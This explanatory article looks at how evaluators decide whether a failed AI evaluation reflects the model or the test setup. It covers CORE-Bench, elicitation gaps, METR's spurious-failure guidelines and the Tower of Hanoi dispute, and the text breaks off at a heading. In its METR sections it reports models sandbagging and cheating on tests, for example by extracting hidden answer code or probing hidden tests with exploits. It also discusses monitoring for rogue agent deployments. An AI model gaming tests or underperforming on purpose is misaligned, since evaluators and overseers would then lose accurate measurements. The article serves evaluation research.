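# Blaming the prompt or the model when an AI evaluation fails

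## What a failed test can and cannot show

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator sets an AI system a task, records what it does, and scores the result. Companies use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is fit to release. Governments and outside researchers use them to check the companies. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and write a reply to a written request, called the prompt. Many now run as agents, with software that lets the model open files, run code and take many steps before it finishes. A low score therefore reflects both the model and the test setup, and someone has to work out which of the two caused it.

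CORE-Bench is a test that gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.12 where the answer on file was 96.124991…, and the scoring program marked it wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the model first scored 42% overall, and 95% after a researcher had looked into the failures.

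*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's team, attributes the model's rise from 42% to 95% to two changes. Switching to a different harness, or scaffold (the software that sends the model prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory), raised the score to 78%. Correcting the scoring of eight tasks and dropping a ninth whose dataset was no longer online raised it to 95%. Only the two remaining failures look like the model's own. One involved software dependencies, and the other involved picking out the relevant results.

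The same switch of harness would have misled anyone testing an older model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% on the team's original harness and almost ten points lower on the new one. The team was unsure why, but guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with its own harness, or that the old harness's detailed instructions, which help weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

A failed test can have several causes besides the harness and the scoring. The model may lack the ability, or it may be deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. The prompt may be unclear. The token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (measured in word fragments called tokens), may run out too early. The task may also be impossible as written. Anthropic describes a flaw in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where a task could ask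 for a script without saying where to save it, while the checks looked in one particular place. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 attempts.

Faults in the model, the prompt and the grader are easy to mistake for one another. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested language models on many rewordings of the same instructions. Changing the single word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one small model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. But part of the study's evidence relies on exact string matching. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of this sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they were worded differently.

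### Capability, reliability and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, such as writing prompts, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts or more computing time, and giving it extra training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the gains elicitation can bring to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

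Write s(m, e) for the score that model m gets, on average over many runs, under elicitation e. Then:

- Capability is the maximum of s(m, e) over a stated set E of methods and budgets.
- Reliability is the average of s(m, e) over the conditions of actual use, with common conditions counting for more.
- The elicitation gap is capability minus the score the evaluator observed.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 30%, 50% and 90% under three prompts that its users type equally often. Its capability is 90% and its reliability is about 57%. An evaluator who tries only the second prompt reports 50%, which leaves an elicitation gap of 40 points. An evaluator who tunes the prompt reports 90%, which is correct for capability but overstates reliability by 33 points.

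Capability is the maximum over E, so, leaving aside luck, a score from inside E can match or understate it but never overstate it. Reliability is an average, so a single score can be above or below it, and a score from a setup the evaluator has worked hard on will usually be above it. Luck matters when the test is short. If an evaluator tries a hundred prompts on twenty questions, the best score will be partly due to chance, and the evaluator should rerun the best-scoring prompt on fresh questions before trusting the result.

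Rankings can also change with the choice of measure. On one of their benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models built on LLaMA did about as well as models built on T5 when each got its best instruction, but had lower average scores because they did badly on many rewordings. A company that will write one good prompt and keep it should look at the maximum, while one whose customers write their own prompts should look at the average.

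In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm, and deliberately separate it from success. They measure the consistency of outcomes on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1 and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. This score is useful to know, but it is different from how often the agent succeeds.

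### Which methods count

The definition of capability depends on which prompts the set E includes. If E includes every prompt, it includes prompts that contain the answer and ask the model to repeat it. Every model that can copy text would then score 100% on everything, and the maximum would measure nothing. So E has to exclude prompts that give the answer, as well as less obvious help, such as a hint from someone who has seen the solution or files left over from an earlier attempt. Anthropic found that Claude did better on some internal tests by reading the records of previous runs. A workable rule is that a method counts only if someone who did not know the answer could have used it.

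The format of a question can help reveal the answer. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks the reader to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will pass the second. Both results are valid evidence, but of different abilities.

How far E should extend is harder to settle. For tests of dangerous abilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the effort at roughly what a motivated bad actor would put in. That standard is sensible but incomplete because, as AISI points out, such actors differ in skill, money and computing power. Each kind of attacker therefore has a different E, and the model has a different capability relative to each. The Google DeepMind paper also concedes that there will always be some further way to improve the score,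 and it treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

### Thirty tries, and five in a row

Repeated attempts show most clearly why one number cannot serve both purposes. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which evaluators call pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, or pass^k.

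What a success rate means in practice depends on how many attempts are made and how many must succeed. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who can try 30 times will get at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, about 96%. Even at a 90% success rate, a user who needs five successes in a row has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting them.

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, an evaluator who gives it five attempts will see only failures 59% of the time. The evaluator needs 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%.

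These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose the 10% is an average over many tasks, and the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. Thirty tries at each task would then succeed on 10% of the tasks, not 96%. Similarly, if a 90% average comes from tasks that always work and tasks that never do, 90% of the tasks will produce five straight successes. Differences between tasks always make retrying less useful and unbroken streaks more common. A shared fault in the setup also makes attempts dependent. Anthropic gives the example of several runs failing because the test machine has too little memory. Success rates for each task would reveal most of these effects, which an overall average hides.

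Retrying also helps only someone who can recognise a success, or who loses nothing by acting on a failure. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a patient given thirty different diagnoses is no better off without a way to tell which one is right.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, then the largest language model ever trained, to a limited group of users, who began to post lists of what it could and could not do. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer among them, replied to the lists of failures with a maxim that *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion thread on the site MetaFilter, was already passing around on 18 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means drawing an answer from the model, a process with some randomness in it.)

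Because capability is the maximum over the methods in E, one good success is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot would require every method in E to fail, and each failed test rules out only the method it used. Branwen's *GPT 3* compares this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident.

Branwen cited Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had scored below chance in OpenAI's own paper. Better prompts raised its score above 70%. Another example was a set of failures that the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them and failed the rest.

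But a success can mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer from its training text or guessed it. Blind guessing on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and thirty blind guesses will almost certainly include the right answer. A new prompt may also fix some errors and cause others. One GPT-3 user wrote a prompt that got the model to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions it had previously answered as if they made sense. When Ernest Davis tried a version of that prompt on other questions, GPT-3 gave the same reply to some meaningful ones and "I don't know" to many easy ones. A model that rejected every question would get full marks on the nonsense, so an evaluator has to test both kinds of question to show that the model can tell them apart.

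The more serious problem is that "you prompted it wrong" can be said after every failure. Another early post, *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, holds that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". If this were literally true, no test could count against any model, because there is always another prompt to try. Testers can avoid this problem by stating the elicitation methods and budget in advance. A single counterexample can then refute a claim such as "No method on this list, at this budget, gets the model above 5%". *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. This applies at least as much to claims that a model can't do something.

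Within a stated E, some failures are better evidence than others. Branwen reports a persistent failure on parity, the problem of saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. GPT-3 put almost exactly equal probability on the two possible answers, however many worked examples the prompt included. This is stronger evidence than a run of wrong answers, because it rules out the possibility that the model favoured the right answer and unlucky sampling hid it. A different kind of prompt might still work. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, has built a method on the related question of whether a failure has an easy fix.

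### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. For example, English speakers struggle to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, not because they have forgotten the grammar.

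Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies the distinction to machines, drawing on two cases with opposite results. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, so they have the knowledge and poor motor control hides it. Chimpanzees raised around people do not learn to speak, and their vocal tract might be to blame. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't need to speak, a real limit became the better explanation.

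Human test scores have the same ambiguity. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and warns that their average score reflects what paid internet workers do at a given rate of pay. Whether any human could solve a puzzle is a separate question, and its answer is likely to hold for longer.

Capability is the best result measured across a list of methods, while competence is something inside the system that an investigator infers. A memorised answer raises capability without raising competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, criticise researchers for making allowances for humans that they deny to models. In one study of nested grammar, humans beat language models, but only the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did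 as well as humans or better.

Language models matched average human performance on analogies between strings of letters, then did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had run the original tests, blamed the drop on counting. The shuffled version requires a model to count positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Supplying the tool can show whether counting caused the drop, but not whether counting is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill that the test also requires. That depends on how one defines analogical reasoning.

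In the best-known case, from 2022, a change of prompt overcame what had looked like an inability to reason in steps. Language models did poorly on problems that need several steps of reasoning until two groups, led by Jason Wei and Takeshi Kojima, got them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Kojima's group used an instruction that was little more than "think step by step", and performance rose substantially. GPT-3 users had stumbled on the technique two years earlier. Branwen records that the model failed a simple maths problem in one go but solved it when the user recast it as a dialogue with an anime character.

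The earlier failures were only partly a prompting mistake. A model of this kind does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and theoretical work shows that many sequential problems cannot be solved in a single pass, so the limit was real for direct answers. The new prompt got round it by making the model write more, and so compute more, much as pen and paper help someone who cannot do a sum in their head. Millière and Rathkopf separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of extra computation, using an experimental model that can take extra internal steps without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks into mason jars, in which the writer needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same prompt, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more steps.

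## METR's method for separating fixable failures from real ones

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for measuring what an AI agent can do, and most of them concern failed runs. An evaluator with about a month cannot try every prompt and harness that users, or someone who had stolen the model, might try later. METR therefore asks for a moderate amount of elicitation, followed by a close reading of the remaining failures. The evaluator corrects the score for failures that have an easy fix, assuming that someone will find it, but still counts failures that nobody can see how to fix.

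Another reason METR required evaluators to work to raise the score is that this makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of its abilities intact.

### From the first run to the final score

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples) so that it follows instructions and uses its tools properly. The harness should be the best one available, and must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer, and manage a task too long for its context (the text it can take in at once). If there are several versions of the model or harness, the evaluator uses whichever scores highest. The token budget should also be generous. In an example protocol published with the guidelines, METR (2024) recommends a budget worth at least twice the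 cost of paying a human to do the task.

The evaluator then runs the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks. After each round, the evaluator looks for the most important causes of failure and changes the prompts, the training or the harness to address them. The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures are left. For other failures, METR lets the evaluator stop after addressing the five biggest causes if new ones keep turning up.

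The model attempts the test set only after this. The evaluator has not used these tasks for tuning, so the results show whether the improvement carries over. Real failures still count as failures, but the evaluator can correct spurious ones at this stage by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching over the failure and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.

On the AXRP podcast (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024), METR's Beth Barnes explained that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR wanted a protocol that also covers how to prepare the model and what to watch for when it runs.

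### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

A spurious failure is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's ability. One of METR's examples is a harness bug that cuts off part of the task instructions before the model receives them. Another is a refusal on ethical grounds, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. An agent may also submit its answer without checking it, even with plenty of its token budget left, and a reminder in the harness could fix that.

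A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task. The term "real" is slightly too strong, because METR also includes failures that a much better harness would fix, if that harness would take a lot of work to build.

METR calls its third category tradeoffs. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before finishing. Telling it to check less would let it finish that run, but might cause careless mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator may treat tradeoffs as spurious and correct them, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain on the test set.

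To count as spurious, a failure must have an easy remedy, such as a bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the harness. The remedy must also work on practically any task, which rules out tradeoffs. METR adds three tests for a model's bad habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should be able to learn to recognise it, and the mistake should usually go in the same direction. For example, a line in the prompt might correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but it won't help one that overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, because that model is bad at judging difficulty.

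METR makes a similar distinction for missing knowledge. A failure is spurious if the model lacked information that the evaluator could put in every prompt, such as today's date. The failure is real if the model lacked a hint useful for only one task, because otherwise evaluators could give away part of the answer and call it elicitation.

Failures caused by bugs always count as spurious, whether the bug is in the harness, the task or the scoring. The CORE-Bench program that marked 96.12 as wrong had a scoring bug.

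### Checks on the evaluator

A developer testing its own model may want a low score, since a high one could delay the release, and the easiest way to get a low score is to call every failure real. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs, which record what the model wrote and did. Every failed run needs a short explanation of what went wrong. The reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluator had an acceptable reason for not fixing it. Acceptable reasons include that the failure never came up on the development set, that the evaluator tried to fix it there but the fix didn't work or didn't carry over to the test runs, or that the evaluator was busy with the five biggest causes of failure.

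Other warning signs show up in the scores. The success rate should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation, while successes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the harness may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. If the total drops after the evaluator removes or reruns spurious failures, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

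METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known. A harder check is to use a model trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have used is large enough. In the first declaration, they vouch only that no approach they know of would predictably bring a large gain within a week. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that does. METR would like a second team to test the first declaration afterwards by trying to beat the score.

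### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 40 runs on the test set and fails 20 of them, for a raw score of 50%. The evaluator reads the failed transcripts and sorts them:

- Eight are spurious. In three the harness cut off the instructions, in three the model refused, and in two it submitted an unchecked answer.
- Five are tradeoffs, in which the agent spent its budget on over-careful checking.
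- Seven are real, with faulty technical reasoning.

Suppose that five of the eight spurious failures succeed when the evaluator fixes the cause and reruns the task, and six succeed when the evaluator patches the run and lets it continue. Of the five tradeoffs, three succeed when rerun and four when patched.

| Treatment | Correcting spurious failures only | Correcting tradeoffs as well |
|---|---|---|
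| No correction | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Fix and rerun | 25/40 = 62.5% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Patch and continue | 26/40 = 65% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Count as successes | 28/40 = 70% | 33/40 = 82.5% |

METR's rules allow the score in every row after the first, so two honest evaluators who agree about all 20 failures could still report results 20 points apart.

Counting a spurious failure as a success is the easiest way to handle it and the most generous, because it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. But a model that never saw its full instructions might still have misunderstood the technical problem if it had seen them, and only a rerun could test that.

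Reruns bias the score upward because they give failed runs a second chance without retesting lucky successes. If all eight failures were just bad luck on tasks the model solves half the time, a useless fix would still appear to rescue about four of them and add ten points to the score. An evaluator can catch this by also rerunning the failures without the fix.

Disagreements about how to sort the failures also change the score. If a second reader decides that three of the seven real failures were spurious and counts them as successes, the score rises from 70% to 77.5%. If the reader instead reclassifies three of the eight spurious failures as real, the score falls to 62.5%.

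Correcting spurious failures can move a model across a safety threshold. In its example protocol, METR groups tasks into levels by how long they take a human, starting at one to four minutes, with each level about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get L, and calculates a "horizon" of 4ᴸ minutes. Adding 0.5 to L therefore doubles the horizon, whichever levels the increase comes from. An agent that succeeds on 100%, 90%, 60% and 20% of tasks at the first four levels, and on none above, has L = 2.7 and a horizon of about 42 minutes. If correcting spurious failures raises the 60% to 80% and the 20% to 40%, L becomes 3.1 and the horizon about 74 minutes. That is above METR's very conservative bound of one hour, below which it thought a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely.

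### How solid the categories are

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural clusters, or that failures in each category behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Some of METR's categories are hard to tell apart. METR classes giving up on a task with plenty of budget left as spurious, but giving up too easily on one approach as a tradeoff. It treats a browsing tool's failure to display part of a web page as a tradeoff if the fix would help with only that page, even though the failure looks like a bug. Bad mental arithmetic is a tradeoff if the model could have written code instead, and a real failure if it had no alternative. Two careful readers could easily disagree about a transcript in which an agent tries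 one method, does arithmetic without writing code and stops early.

The definition is also partly circular. One criterion for a spurious failure is that it is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, which is what the evaluator is trying to establish. In practice, evaluators rely on the other criteria, especially the prediction that the failure is easy to fix. They can test that prediction by making the fix and checking whether scores rise on new tasks.

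METR acknowledges in its list of limitations that evaluators will overestimate the model if they treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss spurious ones. They will also underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure. For instance, an agent might choose a mediocre plan in every run without making a single mistake that a reader could point to.

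METR leans towards overestimation, which is reasonable for dangerous-capability evaluations, the tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm. A false alarm takes time and more testing to resolve, whereas a missed ability may lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs. But a business choosing an agent for its customers needs to know how reliable it will be for them, and they will encounter the refusals and truncated prompts. The uncorrected 50% may therefore be the better guide to reliability, provided the test setup resembles the customers' own.

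### No upper bound for o1-preview

METR learned how hard this work is to finish in 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early member of a new family of models. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains that the company trained these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

METR ran o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on its tasks in autonomous work and AI research. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. A little work on the harness had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. The models' strong reasoning and planning also made METR doubt the scores. METR had access to the models for only about ten days.

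The result was therefore a lower bound on the models' capability, with no upper bound. This is a serious problem for any company that has promised to add safeguards once a model passes some threshold, because the company has to know whether the model is still below it. New kinds of model are the most likely to surprise evaluators, who have also had the least time to learn what works with them.

The increase in scores would have depended on how many of the failures that looked fixable really were. One of METR's evaluators later said that its criteria for spurious failures were rather broad, and estimated that in experiments with earlier models a small effort had been enough to fix about half of them. In the worked example, that would mean fixing four of the eight spurious failures. Even if all four then succeeded, the score would be 60%, compared with 70% when the evaluator counts all eight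 as successes. The estimate is one person's impression, but it bears on the method's central assumption and is a good reason to prefer reruns.

### How much elicitation added to GPT-4

Earlier in 2024, METR (2024) tried to measure elicitation gaps directly so that evaluators could add a safety margin for improvements they had not made themselves. METR built a series of agents from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on a mix of moderately easy tasks.

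OpenAI's work on its models after initial training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. That was about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools brought smaller gains, which were not statistically significant.

A comparison between model versions could therefore be very misleading if one had received much more of this later training than the other. METR's own small gains are harder to interpret. A competently fine-tuned model may have little capability left to draw out, METR may not have found the right changes, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

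METR thought that a team could probably do significantly better, especially with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also warned that the tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the benefit of the later training.

Unlike in this result, a little work on the harness made a large difference with o1-preview. The most likely explanation is that METR knew GPT-4 better. It had long experience of building agents from GPT-4, and OpenAI had spent time improving that model for such uses, whereas o1-preview was new to METR and behaved differently. If this explanation is right, a safety margin measured on an established model will be too small for a new one.

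### More help from developers

METR has since asked developers for more than access to a finished model. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

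When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex (OpenAI's own harness), and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual refusals. Under the 2024 guidelines, an evaluator would have had to remove refusals by fine-tuning or correct for them afterwards. A developer can remove refusals more quickly and probably more thoroughly, but the evaluator then has to trust that the altered model is otherwise the same.

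METR has also widened the evidence it uses. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), and confidential information about how AI companies use their agents as evidence for its Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could not hide a large "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without permission) from an active investigation. This conclusion is firmer than the one about o1-preview, and METR could state it without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But it depends on private information and METR's judgement, so outsiders will find it harder to check than a test score.

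### Runs that cheat

The 2024 guidelines deal mainly with failures that should perhaps have been successes. By 2026 METR was struggling with the reverse problem of models succeeding by cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

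The treatment of these runs makes an enormous difference to the result. METR now reports a time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. (This is a different calculation from the horizon in the 2024 protocol.) For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
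|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding such runs avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

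METR's standard method is the least cautious of the three for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability. It is still easy to defend, since an answer the model got by exploiting the test is no evidence that it can do the work. But finding an exploit also takes skill, and someone worried about hacking should record that skill separately.

METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some cheating is partly due to elicitation. The most informative response would be to close the exploit, state the rules clearly and run the task again. The 2024 guidelines allow this for a successful run if the task has a clear bug. METR kept that permission narrow because it feared that developers would dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious.

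### Longer tasks and harder judgements

Part of the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol came from the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for February notes that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. They therefore reveal little about a model that can do several days' work. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks and moved to new testing software. Its revised estimates mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, which suggests that the old software had not badly distorted the original estimates.

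In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described public models as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that it expected to take humans far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. At that rate, a model released a year later could complete tasks about eight times as long. An evaluator who spends several months working through a model's spurious failures will therefore be describing a model that newer ones have overtaken.

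METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Failures of this kind are harder to sort than failed software tasks. A transcript can show that a prompt lost half its instructions, but if an evaluation design is dull or misses the point, the model may lack judgement or may not have known what METR's staff were looking for. METR could test the second possibility by giving the models examples of designs its staff had found useful, then having the staff score a new batch without knowing which designs came from the improved prompt.

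## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over reasoning models

Researchers spent much of 2025 disagreeing about why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, even though a short program can check every move. When a model designs a poor evaluation, by contrast, it is hard to say exactly what a good one would have looked like.

The puzzle has three pegs, with N disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player has to move the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other N − 1 on top of it. If T(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, this gives T(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles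 the number of moves, but the procedure stays the same.

### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as o1-preview did. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tasks that they could make harder one notch at a time without changing the rules. They chose four:

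- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers swap ends of a row that has one empty space. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

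The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini as well. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and provided no tools. A simulator replayed each list of moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and at larger sizes the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of budget left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of a fundamental limit in how these models reason.

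### The comment that blamed the test

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed most of the failures to the test. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen argues that a 15-disk solution, at about ten tokens per move, needs some 330,000 tokens, five times the budget. Lawsen also cites a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An automatic scorer would count that as a failure to solve the puzzle.

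But the same arithmetic gives about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and only 2,550 for eight, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse well. It assumed that models write out the full list again at every step of their reasoning, and readers pointed out that they don't. The revised version instead suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

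Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. Apple used six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. That version of the puzzle has no solution, so every model scored zero however well it reasoned.

Lawsen also changed the question, asking models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no percentages or number of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a statistically strong result.

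### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

The main weakness of the Lua test is that writing the program is a different task from executing it, and more trials would not have fixed that. The program is a few lines long and hardly changes between three disks and fifteen. It is also a standard programming exercise, so a model can probably recall it from training. A model that executes the program by hand must keep track of every disk, and of which sub-stack it is moving, for hundreds of steps, whereas a model that only writes the program leaves that work to a computer.

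In Apple's experiment, models failed even with the procedure in the prompt, so ignorance of it cannot explain the failure. Lawsen's result confirms that models know the procedure but does not test whether they can follow it. Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a write-up of a journal club's discussion, likewise finds that token limits do not explain these failures. Shin also notes that the prompt told models they "can" use the algorithm, which left them free to ignore it.

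The better test depends on what the model will be used for. Someone choosing a coding assistant should care whether the model can write a program that solves the puzzle, while someone who wants a model to work through a long checklist without tools should care whether it can list the moves correctly. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing themselves to a teacher who has students integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly.

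Lawsen later wrote that the comment was meant as "obvious satire", in a follow-up quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*. Lawsen then learned from a researcher that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality, and wrote, "That's when I realised I'd messed up." Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls the comment an "error-ridden joke". Shin's group had discussed it as a genuine rebuttal from Anthropic researchers, and Shin had to publish a correction.

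The River Crossing objection is correct whatever Lawsen intended, because anyone can check the mathematics. His intent matters more for the Lua test, since readers have only his word for how well the models did.

### River Crossing

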